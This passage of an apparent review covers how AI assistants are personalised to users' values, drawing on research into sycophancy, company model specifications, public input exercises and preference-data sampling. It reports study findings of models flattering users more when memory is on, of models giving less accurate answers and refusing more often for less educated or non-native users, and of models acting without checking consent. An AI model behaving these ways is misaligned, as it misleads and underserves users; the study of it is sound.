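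### What memory and apparent identity do to answers

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing more about a user makes a model more sycophantic. The study collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without this context. It measured excessive agreement separately from how far a model's answers reflected the user's viewpoint. A stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, up to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Synthetic conversations also made some models more agreeable, with a 15% increase for Llama 4 Scout. Part of the effect may therefore come from having any long conversation in the prompt, rather than from knowing the person.

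In the study, models reflected users' viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately. This is difficult for developers because a better profile helps an agent both speak for its user and flatter them. The study had 38 participants and used models from 2025, so it is not a good guide to how sycophantic newer agents are. It still gives developers good reason to test an agent with its memory switched on, since a test with an empty memory would miss the increase.

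A model may also give some users worse answers because of who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of invented users before questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Accuracy fell for users with less education or weaker English, and fell most for those with both. Claude 3 Opus, one of the three models tested, refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt contained no biography.

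These models are now several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the test isolates a kind of adaptation that respecting users' values cannot justify, because the correct answer to a science question is the same for everyone and none of the invented users had asked for a less accurate one. A developer can easily repeat the test by changing only the user's biography and comparing the answers.

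### Adopting values without imitating a group

An agent can adopt a person's values without behaving like a typical member of that person's demographic group. For the retired woman, it should rely on her own remarks about exhaust fumes, because a guess based on her age would probably be wrong.

A model can make a similar mistake when it bases a specific recommendation on a user's broad political views. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) reports that AI models recommend that left-wing voters in Japan vote for the Communist Party. A voter who describes herself as left-wing may not accept everything in that party's programme, or may prefer to vote for a more moderate party with a better chance of winning. An adviser would need to ask about both before recommending a party.

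Speech is another part of identity that an agent might copy. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang to answer questions with the help of suggestions from a language model. Some received the suggestions in standard American English and others in the variety they said they spoke.

Both groups relied more on the suggestions in standard English, even though speakers of queer slang had a stronger sense of interacting with someone when the model used their slang. Speakers of African American English also trusted and preferred the standard version. A developer who assumed that people want an agent to sound like their community would therefore have been wrong about both groups, at least for this task.

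The study does not show that every speaker disliked the imitation, and it tested help with questions, not months of conversation with a familiar assistant. Nor does it change the fact that an agent should understand African American English and serve its speakers equally well, whichever variety it writes in. Kirk and colleagues count better service for dialect speakers as a benefit of personalisation. Developers can provide that benefit and have the agent answer in the dialect only if the user asks.

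### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and colleagues want to keep the benefits of personalisation by limiting what users can change. The formula for a personalised agent, π(a | s, h, p), does not restrict what the user's preferences p can change. They might affect something as minor as the length of a sentence or as serious as whether the model writes a threat.

A developer therefore has to decide which aspects of an agent's behaviour can vary, and by how much. For example, an assistant might express different political views to different users, but only views compatible with liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism.

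*Personalisation within bounds* divides decisions about an agent's behaviour among three actors. The model provider, which makes the language model available, must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence or written child abuse material. The provider, or a company that builds an application with the model, can then add its own restrictions on what the model may do, as well as requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints when a user asks whether cannabis should be legal. Users decide the rest, but they cannot override the provider's or the company's rules.

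Suppose the town council gives every resident an assistant and requires it to present arguments on both sides of local issues. The woman could choose short answers that begin with the effects on air quality, but she could not remove the arguments against the closure. A neighbour who paid for a different assistant could get one-sided answers whenever he asked about the street, if its provider and developer allowed them.

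In the 2024 version, Kirk and colleagues describe the same structure as a space within the limits set by law and by each organisation. One developer might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only positions near the centre. Philosophical traditions can also support different limits. Kirk and colleagues suggest that Mill would permit personalisation that harms nobody else, while Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might ask whether it strengthens or weakens the common good.

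The tiers specify who may decide but give much less guidance on what they should decide. The law forbids threats, and almost nobody objects to a user choosing the tone. Political persuasion usually falls between these cases, where companies have discretion. A company's rules for a widely used model also apply to every application that uses it, so a few providers can set the limits for most users.

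### The rules that companies have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its rules for model behaviour, distinguishes rules that nobody outside the company can override from defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning. The hard rules mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. The defaults apply when a user or developer has expressed no preference.

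Defaults differ in how easily a user can change them. The assistant can adjust its tone and style in response to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly told to. If the woman writes short, angry messages about the council, the assistant may answer more briefly, but it should not conclude from her anger that she wants a one-sided account of the plan. If she asks for one, the assistant can write it, because she will know that it is one-sided.

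This rule responds to the worry about sycophancy, because it stops a user's mood or history from quietly changing the substance of an answer. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and the document describes only the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A memory feature that retrieves a one-sided selection of the woman's remarks could therefore slant an answer even if the model followed every rule.

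OpenAI has also tried to measure political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a news article from October 2025, describes tests for whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic from one side. The article criticises the company for never defining "bias". This matters for personalisation because the tests would count some deliberate adaptation to a user's politics as a fault.

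Anthropic takes a similar position on contested topics. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, its Claude models should give balanced information on political questions by default and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Businesses that build products with Claude can change some defaults, for instance to provide one-sided arguments in an app for practising debates. Both companies thus make balance the default and allow one-sided help when somebody requests it.

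OpenAI says its models should follow users this far because benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one the models should pursue independently. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. This is a serious argument against an agent that overrules its user whenever it disagrees. OpenAI still has moral influence, however, because it writes the defaults and many users never change them.

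### Who should set the limits

Gabriel argues that developers should seek a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than look for the one true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if developers found that theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone of it, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Imposing it anyway would be a form of domination.

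One way to decide how far an agent should take on its user's values is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, even if they support them for different reasons. A religious believer might defend human rights because life is sacred, and someone else because they reduce suffering. But broad agreement often hides disagreement about details. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics by Jobin and colleagues found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but interpreted them in very different ways. Companies and other private organisations had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little representation.

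Another way is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance. A resident behind the veil would not know whether she was the woman with asthma, the shopkeeper or the neighbour who cannot walk far. Gabriel thinks that people in this position would probably want AI to be safe and, somewhat more tentatively, to stay open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose. In the street closure case, this gives everyone a reason to make assistants available to all residents, but it leaves open how strongly an assistant should argue for its user's side.

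Lastly, Gabriel suggests combining people's actual opinions through voting and discussion. Rules for combining opinions have mathematical limits too, but AI companies have begun to ask the public for its views. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) supports such efforts, arguing that an assistant should respond to the needs of both its user and society, under principles from a fair public process.

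Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an early exercise of this kind in 2023, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large discussions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

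They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The public's model showed less social bias on a test covering nine categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this exercise and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The public therefore had a small effect on a product, and the company decided how large that effect would be.

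For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge responses to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants did not read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

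The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They usually agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how one model interpreted the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this. The company looked for preferences the participants shared and used the disagreements to propose changes. It did not ask the participants to approve the final wording.

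LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also gave substantial support to political content tailored to particular people, but the company kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed a decision on it.

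OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is defensible. Someone ranking four responses in isolation has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of personalised messages, and OpenAI notes that the study was not designed to capture these wider effects. But this was one of the clearest disagreements between the public and the company about personalisation, and the company's view prevailed. OpenAI consulted participants but did not give them the authority to set the limits.

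### Sorting five requests

Suppose the retired woman asks her assistant to write her comment in short, blunt sentences. She then asks whether the street should close. She says that ambulances will not be able to get in, though the plan provides access for them. She asks for a message threatening the shopkeeper who leads the campaign against the closure. Finally, she asks the assistant to submit her form and another in the name of a neighbour who is away.

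The table applies four positions to these requests. Two of them consider only the user, one by following her values and the other by serving her interests. The other two are Kirk and colleagues' tiers and OpenAI's rules.

| Request | Follow her values | Serve her interests | Three tiers | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste: blunt sentences | Adapt fully | Adapt fully | Adapt fully | Adapt fully, even to hints |
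| Contested policy: should the street close? | Argue from her priorities | Recommend what is best for her | Adapt as far as the provider allows | Stay balanced unless she asks for one side |
| Fact: can ambulances get in? | No clear limit if she wants agreement | Adapt the explanation only | Adapt the explanation only, if the provider requires accuracy | Adapt the explanation only, unless she explicitly asks for another stance |
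| Safety: threaten the shopkeeper | No limit unless her values include one | Refuse if it would harm her | Refuse | Refuse |
| Action: send two forms | Send both | Send hers if it helps her; no clear answer on the other | Send hers; law and company rules decide the other | Send hers and limit side effects |

The positions differ most on the policy question. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to explain how the closure would affect her asthma and her walk to the shops, and also to mention the drivers with disabilities who would lose access, since she may read nothing else on the subject. If she then asks for help writing a comment in favour, it can argue her side as strongly as possible, because the comment goes to the council as her opinion and the council will read other people's too.

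On the factual question, her values should not change what the assistant claims is true. Formally, P(c | x, V) should equal P(c | x), where c is the claim that ambulances can get in, x is the question and V is the user's values. Her values can still affect the explanation. Since she distrusts the council, the assistant might point her to the fire service's comments instead of the council's leaflet. Her circumstances, unlike her values, can change the correct answer to some questions. For example, whether the closure moves her bus stop depends on where she lives.

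The threat shows why an agent should not trade safety against other considerations. Bao and colleagues criticise systems that add up separate scores, because a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious violation. If the threatening message scores 9 for helpfulness and −5 for safety, while a refusal scores 1 and 2, the message wins by 4 points to 3. Bao and colleagues recommend applying hard constraints first, which rules out the message before any scores are added. Next, if the agent lacks important information, it should ask, decline or pass the decision to someone else. It should choose between showing several views, adapting to the user and consulting the people affected only when there is stable disagreement about values.

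This order also helps with the two forms. The tiers in *Personalisation within bounds* concern a model's responses, which the user can ignore, but sending a form has effects that the user can't undo that way. Users of agents seem to care about this difference. In the posts about OpenClaw that Ma and colleagues analysed, the values people expressed concerned what the agent cost, what it could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask, more than the output of the underlying model. An agent that shared all of the woman's political views could still fail her by sending the form before she had checked it.

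The second form would be on behalf of someone who has not asked for it, so the assistant should first find out whether the neighbour agreed and whether the council accepts forms from other people. Models often skip such steps. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately hard, so this result does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. The retired woman is confident that her neighbour "would say the same", but the assistant should notice that the neighbour's own view is missing. If the neighbour has her own assistant, that assistant is in a better position to ask her.

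## Collecting preferences from the people to be represented

To learn what the residents of a town want, a developer has to ask some of them. The developer must choose a population, find a way to reach it, decide how many people of each kind to recruit, write the questions, prepare responses for them to judge, and decide how many people will judge each one. Training can only use what the data contain, so it cannot recover a preference lost at any of these stages.

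### Whom to ask

The population might be just the town's 1,000 residents, or also include the shopkeepers and delivery drivers who work on the street. The sampling frame limits which of them the council can reach. A register of residents includes nearly everyone who lives in the town, while an online survey panel includes only people who have signed up to answer questions for money.

Quotas fix in advance how many people from each group take part, and weights correct the proportions afterwards. Younger residents make up 60% of the town but only half of an equally split sample, so each of their answers gets a weight of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each older resident's answer gets a weight of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Applying these weights changes the sample's result from a tie to 54%, the same as the town's.

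Neither method helps if participants differ from other members of their group. Older residents who join an online panel might drive less than their neighbours, so 45% of them support the closure instead of 30%. The weighted total would then be 60%, six points too high, even though the sample had the right share of older people.

A developer can also choose whom to ask next based on earlier answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) discusses methods that pick annotators to capture diverse judgments, or pick people and questions together based on how much information the answers should add. This saves money when interviews are expensive. But the resulting sample is deliberately unbalanced, so anyone estimating how common a view is has to correct for how the method picked people.

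### PRISM: linking judgments to profiles

Many earlier preference datasets recorded which of two responses someone chose, but little or nothing about that person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked each judgment to a detailed profile of the person who made it. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38. Participants first completed a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and rated how important various qualities were in a language model. Of these, 1,396 people then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

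The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued with the highest-rated model, and afterwards rated what had mattered in the choice. A slider shows how strongly someone prefers an answer, but two people may use it differently.

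Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers recruited samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to recruit similar numbers from each region of the world, because the countries with the most active Prolific workers would otherwise have dominated. The census-matched samples can support claims about those two countries, at least on those three characteristics, but the dataset as a whole doesn't represent any definite population. It contains only English speakers and leans towards white, Western and educated people.

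Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26, so many people considered it very important and many others hardly cared. Their survey ratings correlated only weakly with what they later said had mattered in real conversations. A developer who collects only general principles may therefore get a different picture of a person from one who collects only choices between answers.

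Model rankings also depended on what participants discussed. The small open model Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in those on freely chosen subjects, while Claude 2 showed the reverse pattern. Topics varied between groups, with older participants talking about elections and travel more than younger ones, and Americans asking about abortion more often than people in any other region.

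The rankings also depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. With random samples of 100 people, Kirk and colleagues could barely tell the ten best models apart. These models are all obsolete, but the differences between groups are still a reason to be wary of any ranking that relies on one convenient group.

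They then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. A random sample of participants picked its favourite, and the researchers measured how the wider population rated that model. Smaller samples more often picked a model that people liked less. Samples of 100 American men served the US population worse than samples of 100 people of all genders. Samples of 100 white Americans seemed to pick models with a slightly higher average rating across the population than representative samples did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. When participants saw the best choice for the Americans beside three other models, they picked it only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

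### Answers that nobody offers

A varied sample of people can still produce narrow data, because people can choose only from the responses they are offered. On a yes-or-no form, the 60 older residents who want exemptions for disabled drivers tick "no", and the council counts them with the people who oppose any closure. Recruiting more of them, or giving their answers more weight, would only add to the "no" total.

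The same thing happens in preference training. If annotators never see a response that includes exemptions, their choices provide no direct evidence of how to score one, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other responses. Developers usually create the candidate responses by having a model answer the same prompt several times, so the range of preferences they can discover depends on how much the model's answers vary.

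*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared that variation with the variation among people. The team, mostly at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses for each. One response was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three so that two took opposite sides on some dimension of values and one was balanced.

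The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

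The researchers gave each person 1 point for choosing a secular-rational response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, then averaged the points. Someone who chose two secular-rational responses, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625. They scored survival and self-expression the same way. Next, 21 language models wrote their own answers to the same prompts. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0. The researchers averaged these scores for each model and repeated the procedure 20 times.

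People's scores varied widely within every country, while nearly all the models' English answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. In English, 41% did. The other 59% preferred answers that were, on at least one dimension, more traditional or more survival-oriented than those of the lowest-scoring model. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

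The 41% excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, so it isn't an approval rating. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given one side two of the four options. With those choices included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although a substantial share in each country still favoured survival values. But the exclusion also removes evidence that many people were content with a typical model's answer.

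It also leaves few choices per person. Of the 20 prompts a participant saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, so a typical American had only five or six scored choices, or about three on each dimension. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, so some of the spread among people is noise. The models' scores averaged many more answers, which would by itself make them vary less. The 41% is good evidence that the models clustered at one end, but only a rough estimate of how many people they failed to serve.

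### Offering answers that differ

When a model independently generated four candidate responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average across the models, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Generating more responses raises these rates slowly. If each response had a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, four responses would include one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴), and it would take 23 to reach 60%, which is more than an annotator could be expected to compare carefully. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help either, because differently worded responses can express the same values.

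The researchers addressed this with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. They prompted a single model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". Since the model generated each response with the earlier ones in its context, it could avoid repeating them. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither.

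Even in small talk, GPT-4o's answers varied more when it wrote them together. Its four independent replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the set it wrote together, one reply suggested five minutes of work first and another defended slowing down for a conversation.

Better coverage also made preferences easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. They then used their AI judge to simulate an annotator who always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer, and trained models on its choices. After direct preference optimisation on the independent answers, a small Llama model gave the more traditional answer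 in 49% of comparisons with its untrained version, no better than chance. This rose to 56% with PRISM's answers and 81% with the negatively correlated ones. Deliberately different answers from one model were therefore more useful for training than separate answers from 21 models. The gains were smaller when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead of training the models, and this method hardly moved the models towards survival values.

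The judge is a weak point in these experiments. Its labels matched human labels on 80–91% of the survey responses, depending on the language and dimension. On 120 comparisons from PRISM prompts, its accuracy was 86% for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. The judge also chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. The comparison between the three candidate sets is still fair, because the same standard, including its mistakes, applied to all of them. But the results show that the models learned what the judge labels as traditional, and religious annotators might label answers differently.

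The two dimensions also limit the conclusions. Inglehart and Welzel used them to explain differences between countries, but in this survey the dimensions explained little of the difference between countries and much more of the difference within each. They also leave out most of what people disagree about, including whether disabled drivers should have access to a closed street. The negative result still holds, because a method that misses two such broad differences is clearly inadequate. The positive result is weaker, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured the improvement only on these two dimensions.

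A model that writes diverse answers can still leave out a view that is rare in its training data. *CommunityBench* (2026) instead uses real Reddit comments as its options, selected to differ in popularity, emotional tone and content, but these come only from people who post on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues also ran a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who could describe their own answer if none of the options suited them. The council could do the same at little cost by asking 30 residents an open question before it prints the form, and adding a box for exemptions if several of them suggest it.

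### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a new dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In each, a paid annotator picked one of four responses. The 3,603 annotators came from the same five countries but were not the 15,000 people in the survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and for 44% of them the annotators explained their choice in writing.

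A recruited sample can differ greatly from its target population. The researchers wanted annotators who resembled the users of generative AI in each country, rather than all adults. They gave the recruiting company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the sample missed several of them. In India 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked the written explanations in English, which probably kept out people with less education. The researchers ran a second round to recruit missing groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it on education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

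*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked whether the choices in Community Alignment would teach a model sycophancy. In 9,432 English comparisons, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one 16.5% of the time and less agreeable 15.7% of the time. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. If an assistant trained on these data became sycophantic, the data would probably not be the cause.

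### Several people, the same responses

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so normally only one person judged each set of responses. This makes disagreement hard to study. If an older participant prefers a cautious answer about cycling and a younger one prefers a bold answer about mortgages, the difference could come from their ages or from the subjects. Kirk and colleagues could partly get around this because participants often wrote similar prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Preferences still differed between people who had asked the same question.

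Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. With a fixed budget, collecting more judgments per prompt means covering fewer prompts, since 1,000 judgments can cover 1,000 prompts once or 100 prompts ten times. Ten judgments are enough to show that people disagree about a prompt, but too few to measure the split precisely. If five of ten people choose a response, the margin of error on that 50% is about 31 percentage points either way.

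For an assistant that has to learn what one user wants, many judgments from each annotator are more useful than a single judgment from each of many annotators. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM.

### Small groups and groups within groups

Suppose the council draws a proportionate sample of 200 residents from the register. It contains 80 older people, of whom 24, or 30%, support the closure. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

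1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people. With p = 0.3 and n = 80, the margin is 10 points, so support among older residents probably lies between 20% and 40%.

Now suppose that the council wants to know about older renters. There are 100 in the town, so 20 are in the sample. If 6 of them support the closure, their support is also 30%, but the margin is 20 points. The true figure could be anywhere between 10% and 50%, which is compatible with near-universal opposition or an even split. (Because the council interviews a fifth of each group, exact margins are about a tenth smaller, at 9 and 18 points.)

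Halving a margin of error takes four times as many people. A proportionate sample would need 800 of the town's 1,000 residents to reveal as much about older renters as about older residents in general. Interviewing 80 older renters and giving each a smaller weight in the total would be cheaper. But every further characteristic divides the groups again. Splitting 200 people by age, tenure and car ownership gives eight groups with an average of 25 people each, and some will have far fewer.

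Large datasets also have too few votes per comparison when people compare many things. HUMAINE, a public ranking of language models by human preference, has about 174,000 votes on 33 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reduced the comparison to 15 models to have enough votes within each ethnic group. The groups cast between 1,392 and 14,266 votes each. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group cast at most about 13 votes per pair on average.

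### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling is a common remedy for small groups. It combines a group's own figure with the figure for a wider group:

estimate = w × (own figure) + (1 − w) × (wider figure), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own figure (roughly half its margin of error), and τ is how much groups of this kind typically differ from the wider figure. The more precise the group's figure is, the more weight it gets.

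Suppose 10 of the 20 older renters (50%) had supported the closure, compared with 30% of all older residents. The standard error for the renters is about 10 points. If subgroups typically differ from the wider group by 10 points too, the weight on the renters' own figure, w, is 0.5 and the estimate is 40%. Its margin of error falls from about 20 points to 14. With 80 renters, the standard error would be about 5 points, w would be 0.8, and the estimate would be 46%.

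Pooling assumes that the renters are similar enough to other subgroups for those groups' answers to help estimate theirs. If older renters are evenly split, perhaps because few of them own cars, the pooled estimate of 40% is ten points too low. Pooling also shifts estimates most for the groups with the least data, so it can hide a small minority with an unusual view, the kind of group a developer may have been trying to find. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for groups with little data if researchers state its assumptions.

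In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied the method to an earlier version of the HUMAINE data. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Participants talked with two of 28 models at once and chose the better one. The researchers gave each model an overall score, plus adjustments for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. They estimated the typical size of the adjustments from the data, starting from the assumption that these were small. They then weighted the adjustments by census shares to estimate each model's score in the whole population.

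People's preferences between models differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 or older. A company that collected feedback mainly from young people would have overrated the model.

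The analysis adds the adjustments together, so it assumes that being older shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their ethnicity or politics. In the town, such a model would use the same adjustment for renting at every age. If renting raised support among younger residents and lowered it among older ones, the adjustment would average the two effects and be wrong for both groups. Additive models need data from far fewer people than separate estimates for every combination of characteristics, but they cannot capture effects specific to one combination.

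### Synthetic respondents

Recruiting real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate them. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) created 1,586 synthetic Americans. They started from US Census Bureau survey records of real people, added personality traits, values and habits, and had GPT-4 remove inconsistent profiles and fill in further details. They then selected 3,868 questions from PRISM that were likely to cause disagreement.

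To produce each preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing any profile, then rewrote the answer to suit one of the personas. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten version. With 200 questions per persona, this gave 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time, but this check is largely circular because GPT-4 had also written the answers.

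The researchers also recruited 80 people to check the personas. Each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers to ten questions. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them, scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But a human and a model may agree about what a retired woman from a small town would say because their answers reflect the same stereotype, and checking whether it is accurate would require asking retired women from small towns.

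Synthetic respondents also cannot show how common a view is. PERSONA takes its mix of ages, incomes and occupations from the census, but a language model generates the opinions. Suppose the council generates 4,000 personas over 60, and 5% of them support the closure. The margin of error would be less than one point, but the estimate would be 25 points below the true figure of 30%. Generating more personas would shrink the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the residents' opinions.

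Weighting simulated groups by their share of the population does not solve this. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models generate several perspectives within each demographic group and combined them to predict opinion survey results. This reduced the error by 8–26% relative to an earlier method. Equal weights for all groups worked better overall than population weights. Population weights should have been the right ones if the simulations were accurate, but the predictions were less accurate for the most heavily weighted groups.

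A better substitute uses real people's survey answers and simulates only the conversation. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in an international values survey with nationally representative samples. Language models turned groups of each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs. In a test with data for India, training on these pairs reduced a model's distance from the country's cultural profile by 18%, compared with 7% for pairs based on invented personas.

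PLURAL uses the survey to determine how common each value is. With 100 people per country, an even split has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so PLURAL has the usual difficulty with small groups. It also assumes that a person's answers about family or religion predict which response they would want from an assistant. The Community Alignment survey gives some reason to doubt this, because the dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did little to separate them when people chose between chatbot answers.

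Personas are still useful for testing software, because a developer can run the same 1,586 profiles against every new version. They could also help the council draft its form. If a few simulated residents propose exemptions for disabled drivers, the council can add that option and let real residents decide whether they want it.

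## Describing a user by demographics, stated values or past choices

If an assistant knows only a resident's age, its best guess is that people under 60 support the street closure and older people oppose it. That guess is wrong for 180 younger residents and 120 older ones, or three residents in ten. The retired woman with asthma is one of them. Her assistant could do better by asking what she values or looking at her past choices, though both can also mislead it.

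### Telling a model to answer as a member of a group

Demographic prompting means telling a model to answer as a member of a group defined by age, gender, race or a similar trait. Occhipinti and colleagues found that when the prompt contains no demographic information, models' ratings are closest to those of White and college-educated raters. They then tested whether naming a group corrects this, using 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. Each prompt gave one or two facts about a rater, such as race and age, before asking for a rating. They compared the probability the model gave to each rating with the ratings of real people from the same group.

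Their similarity score s runs from 0 to 1 and uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how many ratings would have to move, and how far, to make two distributions match. The effect of a prompt is the change in this score:

Δs = s(with the group named) − s(without it)

Naming a group helped 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average across all 11. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on these 12 was close to zero, but it combined gains for some groups with losses for others. Their ratings moved closer to those of White raters, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and further from those of Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black raters, equivalent to moving about 13% of the model's ratings one step in the wrong direction.

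Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task, where the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. On intimacy, Black raters were the only group with a reliable loss (0.018), and on politeness no minority group had a loss. The table compares each group's average offensiveness rating with the model's average rating when the prompt named that group, on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive).

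| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
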